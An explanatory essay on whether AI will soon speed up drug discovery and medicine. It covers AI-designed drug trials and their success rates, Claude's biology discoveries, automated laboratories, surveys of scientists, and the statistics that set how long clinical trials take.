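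Skipping phase 2b saves time but makes a wrong dose more likely. Insilico chose its dose based on data from about 18 patients. In October, *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reported a surprising result from a phase 3 trial of admilparant, Bristol Myers Squibb's drug for the same disease, in about 1,255 adults. The 60 mg dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the 120 mg dose did not.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in what it called the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". GB-0895 had entered phase 3 nine months earlier, so the claim is true only if GB-0895 doesn't count as such a drug. The more important difference between the two drugs is that AI also chose rentosertib's target. If rentosertib works, that will be the first good evidence from a large trial that AI can choose targets,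 the step Jeff Leiden of Vertex blames for most failures.

Insilico's project has so far taken about seven years, including four and a half since phase 1 began. If recruitment takes 18 months, roughly the recent average for phase 3, and the results are good, Chinese regulators might approve the drug in about 2030. The project would then have taken about 11 years, even though Insilico found the candidate in less than half the usual time.

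### Failures and dropped programmes

DSP-1181, usually called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, failed. Exscientia designed it with a Japanese drugmaker to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The early research took less than 12 months, compared with an average of about four and a half years. Phase 1 began in January 2020, and the developers had dropped the drug by 2022.

Other candidates failed when researchers tested whether they worked. BenevolentAI tested an eczema treatment on 91 adults for 28 days in a trial that ended in 2023. The treatment was safe but missed its goals for both itching and inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The company expected the drug to lower blood levels of a marker of nerve damage, but they rose.

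AI-designed molecules can also be unsafe. Schrödinger's software helped to design zasocitinib, a very good drug, but it also helped to design a cancer drug that the company stopped developing in August 2025, after two patients died from the treatment in a phase 1 trial.

Recursion is the best-known company to have cut its programmes. It once aimed to discover 100 drugs that reached human trials in its first ten years. After roughly ten years it had four in trials, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. In May 2025, after merging with Exscientia, it paused one drug and dropped three others, which were for a brain blood-vessel disorder, a genetic condition that causes tumours on nerves, and a bacterial gut infection. Recursion was also trying to save money, so the decisions don't prove that all three drugs were ineffective.

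REC-994, the drug for the blood-vessel disorder, is a reason to be cautious about rentosertib's results. In phase 2, the abnormal clusters of vessels shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. But Recursion dropped the drug after longer follow-up did not confirm the early trend.

Recursion has since restarted the paused programme, and has an encouraging result from another drug, REC-4881. Takeda invented the molecule, and Recursion's AI found a new use for it in treating an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of bowel polyps, some of which can become cancerous. Patients' polyps shrank by a median of 43% over three months, PharmaVoice reports. The trial has no placebo group and is due to end in 2027.

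### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Demis Hassabis founded, had not named a drug candidate or given a drug to any patient or volunteer by 25 November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. Hassabis had expected trials to begin by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026.

Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, as Lichtenberg reported, and another $2.1 billion in May 2026, so lack of money is not the reason. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, says the company raised $5 billion in 2026, but the $2.1 billion figure is better supported. Max Jaderberg, its president, told Fortune that "it's humbling when rubber meets the road" and real laboratory work begins.

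Isomorphic, which started in 2021, is behind Hassabis's own predictions but not slow compared with its competitors. The companies in Haque and Sai-Palm's count took a median of six and a half years from founding to phase 1. If Isomorphic's first drug enters phase 1 at the end of 2026 and needs the usual eight years, regulators could approve it around the end of 2034, just within the decade that Hassabis and Dario Amodei have in mind.

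### What the success rates show

Advocates of AI drug design most often cite figures from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024). It found that 80% to 90% of drugs from companies built around AI succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's historical average. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the average.

This early result came from few drugs. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same rates from PitchBook, probably based on the same data, and says the companies had completed only ten trials. Those ten must all be phase 2 trials, because ten trials across both phases would be too few to produce success rates of 80% to 90% in phase 1 and 40% in phase 2. Four successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

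Newer data are less impressive for phase 1 and no better for phase 2. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase 1 in the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than at similar companies without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had finished phase 3 to compare. IQVIA, which did the analysis, checked that each programme had really used AI, but this left it with a small sample.

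Multiplying the success rates for each phase gives a rough chance that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved. Hardly any AI-designed drugs have finished phase 3, so the calculation assumes they will do as well there as other drugs. The table uses 85%, the middle of Jayatunga's range, for phase 1.

| Drugs | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 and review | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) | 47% | 28% | 50% | 7% |
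| AI-designed (Jayatunga), later stages as in Chancellor | 85% | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| AI-enabled (Roland), later stages as in Chancellor | 75% | 28% | 50% | 11% |
| Industry, 2000–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | 66% | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| AI-designed (Jayatunga), later stages as in Wong | 85% | 40% | 59% | 20% |

Compared with Chancellor's figures, AI-designed drugs are more than twice as likely as ordinary ones to be approved on the older data, and about 60% more likely on the newer data. Compared with Wong and colleagues' rates, they do slightly worse than ordinary drugs, but Wong's method of counting gives higher rates and nobody has applied it to the AI companies' drugs. Chancellor's figures are probably the fairer comparison because they are more recent. Even so, the uncertainty about phase 2 alone means the 17% could be anywhere from about 7% to 30%.

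If the 11% success rate is about right, a company would need about nine AI-designed candidates in trials for each approval, compared with about 15 candidates now. That rate would be close to the 12% that Vas Narasimhan of Novartis hopes for.

### Why phase 1 is the easier test

A drug can pass phase 1 without having any effect on the disease. Rentosertib is meant to treat lung scarring, but the 78 people who took it in phase 1 were healthy. Researchers tested whether the drug caused harm, how much of it reached the blood and how long it stayed there. These are mainly properties of the molecule, and AI can learn to predict them because chemists have measured them in many earlier compounds. Jayatunga and colleagues therefore took the phase 1 result as a sign that AI is good at designing or finding molecules with drug-like properties.

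In phase 2, the drug also has to act on a target that matters in the disease. A better molecule doesn't help if the target is wrong. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, for example, met its safety goal but did not measurably improve the eczema.

The choice of targets may also partly explain the phase 1 results. Most of the AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. Earlier drugs have often shown what side effects to expect from acting on such a target, so a new drug for it is less likely to fail for safety reasons, with or without AI. Jayatunga and colleagues responded to this explanation in a passage that Levin reproduces in a newsletter post. They argued that drugs for less established targets had also passed phase 1, so familiar biology could not be the whole reason.

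Small companies may also continue with a weak candidate that a large company would drop after phase 1, because they have few drugs and need good news for their investors. This could explain part of the gap between AI companies and the industry as a whole, but it matters less for IQVIA's comparison, which was between small companies. Roland also argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through phase 1, more of them would fail in phase 2, which has not happened. This would be a strong argument that the gain is real if the sample were larger.

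### Fifteen million designs for Huntington's disease

A Novartis project from late 2025 shows what AI can do before human trials begin. The company wanted a drug for Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain. It was looking for a molecular glue degrader, a small molecule that sticks an unwanted protein to the cell's disposal system so that the cell destroys it. The molecule also had to pass from the blood into the brain, which most drugs cannot do.

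Novartis used generative AI to design 15 million possible compounds. Its chemists made about 60 of them and found a promising scaffold (a core structure that chemists go on to modify), The Next Web reports. The AI let them consider far more compounds than they could have made and tested.

Novartis has yet to turn the scaffold into a drug candidate, so most of the work remains. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune that AI could eventually cut the average discovery time by five years, but that algorithms cannot replace safety trials in people.

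Scientists have known the gene responsible for Huntington's disease since 1993, so its cause is much clearer than that of Alzheimer's. Tominersen lowers the level of the protein this gene encodes, but Roche stopped giving it to patients in a phase 3 trial in 2021 because it was not helping them. The drug may have been the wrong way to lower the protein, or the patients may have started treatment too late. Novartis cannot learn which explanation is right from a computer ranking of 15 million molecules by how well they should bind and enter the brain.

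## How do AI's results in biology differ from its results in mathematics?

Novartis will need experiments to find out whether its designs for Huntington's disease work, whereas mathematicians needed only computers and about a day to check the most famous AI result of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. In a note reproduced in Willison (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". They had also written the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

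### Why checking a proof is quick

A proof contains all the evidence for its own truth. Each line must follow from earlier lines or accepted axioms by fixed rules, so a program can check it without measurements or expert opinion. Mathematicians took 167 years to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but checking one is mechanical. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checking program works. Both take far less work than reading 17 million lines.

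Quick checking also makes proofs easier for AI to find. A model can try a step, check at once whether it is valid and try another, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) noted that most recent AI discoveries had come in fields where checking is relatively fast, and that the life sciences, where it is slower and more expensive, were only beginning to follow.

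### A new enzyme system

The biological discovery that Dario Amodei announced alongside his September forecast concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to fight viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools. Researchers usually look for new ones with programs that sort DNA sequences by features listed in advance, so they miss any oddity nobody thought to list. An expert reading the DNA might notice it, but nobody can read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether Claude could read the sequences as an expert would.

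*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Copies of the model worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One copy carried out each task and another reviewed it. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the scientists. The most interesting find came from a detour, when one copy was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar.

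The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, but ART has none of the genes that normally accompany CRISPR repeats.

People did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function, though nobody knows what it is. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it can edit a gene. The hope that it can is based on an analogy with the handful of known systems that have the same features, all of which, Anthropic says, can cut, copy or paste DNA.

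Outside scientists were interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

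Whether Claude was first is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also covered his objection.

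The session records that Yoon and colleagues describe are fairly good evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA. Yoon and colleagues also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Neither finding rules out that earlier knowledge influenced where the model looked. This dispute matters for Amodei's forecast, which depends on AI that can make discoveries with little help, but it doesn't affect how close ART is to a treatment.

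ART is a long way from being a medicine. Before the first trial, researchers would have to find out what it does, make it act on a DNA sequence of their choice, get it to work in human cells and deliver it safely to the right tissue. CRISPR took 11 years to go from publication to an approved medicine. If somebody turned ART into an editing tool in 2027 and it then took as long, it would be approved in 2038. Base editing, a newer technique, moved faster, from a first paper in 2016 to first patients in 2022. On that schedule, ART would reach its first patients in 2033, leaving three years for the remaining trials and approval before Amodei's date.

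### Vault particles

On 4 November the same laboratory published a second result, in Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026). Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles found in the cells of people and many other organisms. A typical human cell probably holds about 10,000 of them. Biologists first isolated vaults in 1986 and still don't know what they are for. Mice can live without one of the components. Biologists can learn what a human protein does by studying its relatives in bacteria, which are simpler, but nobody had shown that the bacterial relatives of the main vault protein form vaults.

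Claude searched about 15 billion proteins for relatives of the major vault protein, which forms the shell of human vaults, and found them in 29 major groups of bacteria. Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues picked 44 of these to test, Claude helped design the DNA for making them, and the team produced them in the bacterium *E. coli*. They report in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* that eight formed vaults. The team used an electron microscope to work out the structure of one in detail. Its shell has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and about 25% more room inside.

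Separating vaults from the rest of the cell usually takes about three days. According to 凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026), Claude helped the team use a column that sorts particles by size, and suggested pouring the contents of the broken cells straight into it. Going from cells to a sample ready for the microscope then took about 90 minutes. Purifying 44 candidates one after another would take 66 hours at that speed instead of 132 days. Claude also ran the software that turns microscope images into a three-dimensional structure. With guidance from the scientists, it produced a first complete model in 34 hours, and the final version took about a week.

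This is strong evidence that AI can speed up work at the laboratory bench as well as at the computer. Even so, the project took almost four months, and the purpose of vaults is still unknown. Athukoralage and colleagues suggest that the particles could serve as containers, because adding segments to the protein makes larger vaults. Researchers who wanted to use one to deliver a drug would have to load the drug, steer the vault to the right tissue and stop the patient's immune system from attacking the foreign protein. Nobody has yet connected the new vaults with a treatment for any disease.

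### Designing proteins and choosing drugs

Claude's protein designs are closer to drug development. Many drugs work by binding tightly to a target, and in the experiment that Anthropic published in August, Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. It decided which part of each target to aim at, ran existing specialist design programs and selected the most promising results. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, including TNFα, the inflammatory protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks.

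Even in the best of the experiment's setups, about 65% of the designs Claude selected did not bind. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound. Against TNFα, the generally weaker of two Claude models succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic does not know why. In mathematics, Claude could have used a proof checker to find and discard its failed attempts, but here somebody had to make each protein before anyone knew whether it worked.

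Binding is also "just the first step" towards a drug, as Anthropic itself says, and small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug. The company has since repeated the exercise with scorpion venom. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes 211 designs that the same two companies tested for binding, but an antidote that a doctor could give to someone who has been stung is still a long way off.

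One of Google's results may reach patients sooner. In 2025 its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the general model Gemini, proposed three kinds of drug for liver scarring. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested them on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, and two of the three reduced the scarring. One of the drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already prescribe for a rare cancer. Its side effects in people are therefore known, so researchers could probably skip some early safety work. They would still need trials in patients with liver disease, and those trials could fail.

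### Why biology needs slower checks

Whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease depends on what it does in people's bodies, so reasoning alone cannot show that it works. Even a flawless argument may start from a false belief about the disease. Researchers have to give the drug to patients and see what happens. Starting with patients would be dangerous and expensive, so they do cheaper tests first, but each of those tests measures something narrower than whether the drug slows the disease in patients.

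| Check | Question | Usual time | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Does every step follow? | Up to a day or so | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Binding test | Does the molecule stick to its target? | Weeks | Whether that changes anything in a cell |
| Cell experiment | Does it change cells as hoped? | Days to weeks | Whether a whole body reacts in the same way |
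| Animal experiment | Does it help or harm the animal? | Months | Whether people react like the animal |
| Phase 1 to 3 trials | Is it safe, and does it help patients? | About eight years | Rare harms and long-term effects |

Results in biology are also less certain. Suppose researchers run trials of 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. A typical trial is large enough to detect a good drug 80% of the time, and a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking good by luck. The trials would give 80 correct positive results and about 22 false ones, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes would be useless. Repeating every successful trial would leave about 65 positive results, with fewer than one false result expected among them. But it would also miss another 16 good drugs and require more years and more patients. A proof checker has no comparable error rate, and running it again takes almost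 no time or money.

The lack of certain answers in biology also makes it harder to train and test AI. Developers can give a model thousands of mathematical problems and score its answers automatically. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of metformin, one of the most common diabetes drugs. After about 30 years, scientists are still not certain what its main target is, so nobody could mark a model's answer right or wrong. Some developers avoid this problem by testing models on simulated cells, whose workings they know exactly because they programmed them. It is unclear how well success in a simulation predicts success with real data.

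### Measurements nobody has made

AI models learn from data, and Fidji Simo argued that much of the data that matters for disease does not exist. An essay in Transformer argues that some of this data will take years to collect, however intelligent AI becomes.

The essay's example is a tumour that has stopped responding to a drug. The tumour's cells carry different mutations, and a sample taken by doctors shows only some of those cells at a single moment. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't see how that cell changes afterwards. They can watch cancer cells evolve in a dish, but a dish has no other organs, and a tumour sends signals to distant parts of the body before it spreads there. Older records won't supply the missing information, because researchers often failed to write down details that later turned out to matter.

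Simo is most hopeful about cancer because of the large collections of data on it, while the essay points out that there is "no Cancer Data Bank" to match the collection of protein structures that made AlphaFold possible. Both may be right, because the existing collections could help AI match patients with treatments or find new targets, but they contain much less about how a tumour changes from week to week inside a patient. The problem is worse for Alzheimer's disease, since surgeons rarely take samples from a living patient's brain.

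The data argument is weaker for DNA and proteins. Yoon and colleagues note that sequence databases double in size about every four years, and nobody has looked closely at most of what is in them. Claude found ART in existing data. If the databases contain many more useful molecular machines, AI could find them without new measurements, which is roughly what Amodei expects. Researchers would still need new measurements to learn what each one does.

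### Better experiments and automated laboratories

Amodei answers the data argument by saying that AI will collect the missing data itself, by choosing better experiments and running them in automated laboratories. There is already some evidence that AI can choose better experiments. Researchers typically have to test about eight protein designs to find one that binds, but they need to test only about three at Claude's best success rate of 35%.

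AI saves less time in biology than in mathematics. Anthropic says that designing proteins usually takes experts days or weeks, and that testing them in the laboratory takes weeks. If each part took three weeks and Claude cut the design to two days, the total would fall from 42 days to 23, making the work 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up the design further would save at most two more days. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 biological models run about four times as fast on average. This makes such projects much cheaper, but the proteins take just as long to make and test.

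AI can also remove delays between experiments. Anthropic gave Claude raw files from instruments that had measured a compound's structure and purity, and Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. Its purity figure was 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Each structural measurement had taken staff only about two minutes of hands-on work, so most of the four days was spent waiting for other jobs. Laboratories could avoid much of this delay by using AI for routine analysis, which chemists repeat for every compound they make.

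Robots can also carry out some experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. The model designed more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, using the results of each round to design the next, while robots did most of the mixing and measuring. The best recipe cost about 40% less than the previous record. The task suited automation unusually well because the protein glows, so a machine can quickly measure how much of it each mixture has made. The new recipe may make research cheaper, but the experiment did not test a treatment.

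Work with animals and living tissue is much harder to automate. Jacob Kimmel, who runs NewLimit, a company that studies ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research. Factory robots repeat the same movements, while a biologist constantly makes small decisions based on faint signals, such as when holding a wriggling mouse pup. Kimmel thinks superhuman AI and better machines could make automated research more realistic. But even then, robots would not speed up the slowest measurements. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug lengthens a monkey's life has to wait for the monkey to die, however many robots are available. Automated laboratories are therefore likely to help most with the early stages of drug discovery, where an experiment takes hours or days.

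### What scientists say about the time they save

The best-known survey of AI's effect on research is consistent with this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported that AI was not helping scientists as much in the laboratory.

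For someone who works 50 hours a week, saving seven means doing the same work in 43, or about 16% faster. That is a large gain for a tool most scientists have used for only a few years, but it is far below the tenfold increase in Amodei's forecast. He would reply that he was describing powerful AI, while the survey measured the help scientists got from the systems they had by September.

The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI systems were much weaker then, so the experiment is poor evidence about today's models, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. A scientist may also count the time AI saved in writing a program and forget the time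 spent correcting it. And the hours saved don't measure the quality of the extra research.

Usage records don't rely on scientists' memories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. The main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), was that scientists use AI most for work it already does well, and not for the problems they call hardest. Such records show what scientists ask for but not whether it leads to discoveries. All three studies come at least partly from companies that sell AI, though Google had little reason to invent a growing backlog.

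The backlog may exist because AI is producing good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, in which case more laboratory capacity would quickly lead to more discoveries. Or AI may be producing many plausible but poor ideas, and testing them all would waste existing capacity. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". If choosing among hypotheses is one of those tasks, giving a laboratory more hypotheses could even slow it down.

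## Could human trials be made much faster?

Even a laboratory that always chose the right hypothesis would have to test its drug in people. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials will be much faster once AI designs better drugs, and guessed that they will take about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, quotes and disputes this remark in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She shares Amodei's goal but doubts that better drugs alone will achieve it.

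### Where the time goes

| Part | What happens | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to start | The company gathers safety and manufacturing data, and a regulator and an ethics board check the plan | Administration |
| Recruitment | Hospitals sign contracts, then find and enrol patients | Administration, and how common the disease is |
| Treatment and follow-up | Patients take the drug and doctors wait for results | The disease, and how well the drug works |
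| Analysis | Staff check the data and statisticians compare the groups | Administration |
| Gaps between phases | The company studies the results, raises money and plans the next trial | Administration and money |
| Review | The regulator decides whether to approve the drug | Administration |

Deep Phenotype estimates that treatment and follow-up take 54 of the 96 months between the first human trial and the first sale. Removing all other delays would still leave four and a half years.

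The other delays are still worth reducing, because patients gain little from most of them. An American company must apply to the FDA before it gives a new drug to anyone, and may begin 30 days later if the agency does not object. Preparing the application takes much longer. According to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), some companies submit more manufacturing data than a phase 1 trial requires, and could save 6 to 12 months by submitting less. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. In informal interviews, people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones.

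The FDA is also trying to shorten the gaps between phases. Hospitals normally send their results to the company, which analyses them before reporting to the agency. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report results to it as they occur, an AstraZeneca trial in a type of lymphoma and an Amgen trial in a type of lung cancer (Pennic, *FDA Announces Real-Time Clinical Trial Pilot Program and Proof-of-Concept Studies*, 2026). Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented them as challenging the assumption that a new drug takes 10 to 12 years (Axios, *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, 2026). Two early trials cannot show how much time the method saves. Companies and academics asked the agency to set specific goals and measures for a proposed pilot of AI in early trials (RAPS, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*).

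### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei's argument is about treatment and follow-up, the longest part of a trial. He wrote in his 2024 essay that trials are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether the drug does more good than harm. He expects AI to produce drugs with much larger effects, which would be easier to detect.

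Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers have an unusually good rat model of the disease, and 83.7% of its phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

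A standard formula helps to settle the disagreement. When a trial counts events such as deaths or fractures, its power to detect an effect depends on the number of events rather than the number of patients. The hazard ratio, HR, is the event rate among people on the drug divided by the rate among people without it. For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% significance level,

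events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)².

If a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth (a hazard ratio, or HR, of 0.8), its trial must run until about 630 participants have died. If the drug halves the rate, about 66 deaths are enough. Suppose 10,000 people take part and 2% of the untreated group die each year. With the weaker drug, about 180 people die each year across both groups, so the trial takes 3.5 years. With the stronger one, about 150 die each year, so the trial takes a little over five months. Alternatively, the company could test the stronger drug for 3.5 years and enrol only about 1,260 people.

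The formula supports Amodei. Teslo is right that a drug's chance of success does not determine how long its trial lasts, but the size of its effect does, and the essay's argument was about the size of the effect. Her osteoporosis example still shows a problem for his argument. Researchers have to compare a new drug with existing care, and where existing drugs are good, the new one can add only a little, so each success makes the next trial longer.

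Recruitment also reduces the stronger drug's speed advantage. If each trial enrols its 10,000 people steadily over 18 months, the stronger drug's trial reaches 66 deaths after about 14 months and the weaker drug's trial reaches 630 after about 51. The stronger drug's trial is then less than four times as fast, instead of eight times.

Amodei's argument works best for deadly diseases. In a cancer that kills half of untreated patients within a year, a trial of just 200 people could show, about nine and a half months after the last patient enrols, that a drug halves the death rate. The leukaemia drug imatinib had a very large effect, clearing the abnormal blood cells in most patients with an early form of the disease. It still took almost three years to get from its first patient in June 1998 to FDA approval in May 2001, which was extraordinarily fast for a cancer drug.

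A drug may also need years of human testing before it becomes highly effective. Amodei counts CAR-T therapy among recent biology's great discoveries, and in the ELIANA trial it put 82% of treated patients into complete remission. Asimov Press describes that result as the product of nearly two decades of clinical studies, in which researchers learned from repeated failures in patients. Amodei allows for "a few tries", but if each takes a year, the first good version will come several years after the first trial.

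### When a large effect isn't enough

Some drugs take time to start working. Suppose a drug halves the death rate, but only after a year of treatment. In the trial of 10,000 people, the first 66 deaths would occur within four months and would fall about equally in both groups. Researchers who stopped the trial then would discard an effective drug. Several cancer immunotherapies have shown such a delay, though usually of months rather than a year.

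A short or small trial also misses rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000 and 5,000 people take it, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will be injured. If only 630 take it, the chance is 6%. A five-month trial cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many people enrol.

In Alzheimer's disease, the length of a trial depends heavily on whether the drug is meant to treat the disease or prevent it. In the main trial of lecanemab, about 1,800 people with early symptoms took the drug or a placebo for 18 months, and those on the drug declined 27% more slowly than those on the placebo. If patients decline steadily, a drug that stopped the decline completely would produce the same difference between the groups in about five months. A trial of a highly effective treatment could therefore be short.

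But Amodei forecast prevention in his essay, and changes in the brain begin 15 years or more before symptoms. Suppose two in every 1,000 healthy participants develop dementia each year. If the drug halved that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would need more than four years to record 66 cases. Most people who fell ill in those years would already have had advanced brain changes when they enrolled, so a drug that stops the disease at its beginning might not help them. Researchers might have to follow people for a decade or more to see the benefit.

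### The Covid vaccines

Amodei's main precedent is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Full approval took until August 2021.

The developers saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally do one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech ran phases 2 and 3 as a single trial. Some animal studies continued while people were receiving doses, and regulators read the data as they came in. Factories made vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, with governments bearing much of the financial risk. Most drugmakers could overlap these steps too, but at a much higher cost. About nine in ten candidates fail, so a company that built a factory for each one would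 waste most of the money unless AI greatly improved the odds.

Covid was spreading so widely that Pfizer's vaccine trial collected cases quickly. Among its roughly 43,000 participants, those on placebo caught Covid at a rate of roughly 7% a year. The trial recorded 170 cases in under four months, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Far fewer cases would have convincingly shown an effect that large. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and Pfizer applied for authorisation as soon as it had them. By then, the wait for safety data was delaying the vaccine more than any shortage of cases.

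If Amodei's two months were counted from the first volunteer, a decision would have been due in May 2020, before the large trials began. Researchers might have got an answer sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but they would have learned less about safety. Even the trials they did run were too small to detect the heart inflammation that the vaccines occasionally cause, mainly in young men. Doctors recognised it in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. Saving time was worth such a risk during a pandemic, but the case is weaker for a pill that healthy people would take for 20 years to prevent dementia.

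The vaccines also had a head start, because earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and researchers had been developing mRNA technology for decades. Covid is therefore good evidence that a trial can be quick when the target is known, the illness is common and the vaccine works within weeks. Most of the diseases Amodei named in the investor video do not meet all three conditions.

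### Measuring something sooner

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures, such as survival. Researchers can often save years by using a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that they expect to predict the outcome patients care about. In cancer trials, they measure whether tumours shrink or how long before they grow again. Since 1992 the FDA has granted some drugs accelerated approval based on such signs, on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit.

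Imatinib won approval this way, and later evidence confirmed that patients lived much longer. The FDA also approved Avastin this way for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after a trial in which the drug roughly doubled the time before the disease got worse. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the drug had dangerous side effects, so the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. Ian Liu and colleagues at Harvard reported in 2024 that only 43% of cancer drug uses with accelerated approval had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial after more than five years. Some of the rest may work, but patients were taking those drugs without knowing whether they did.

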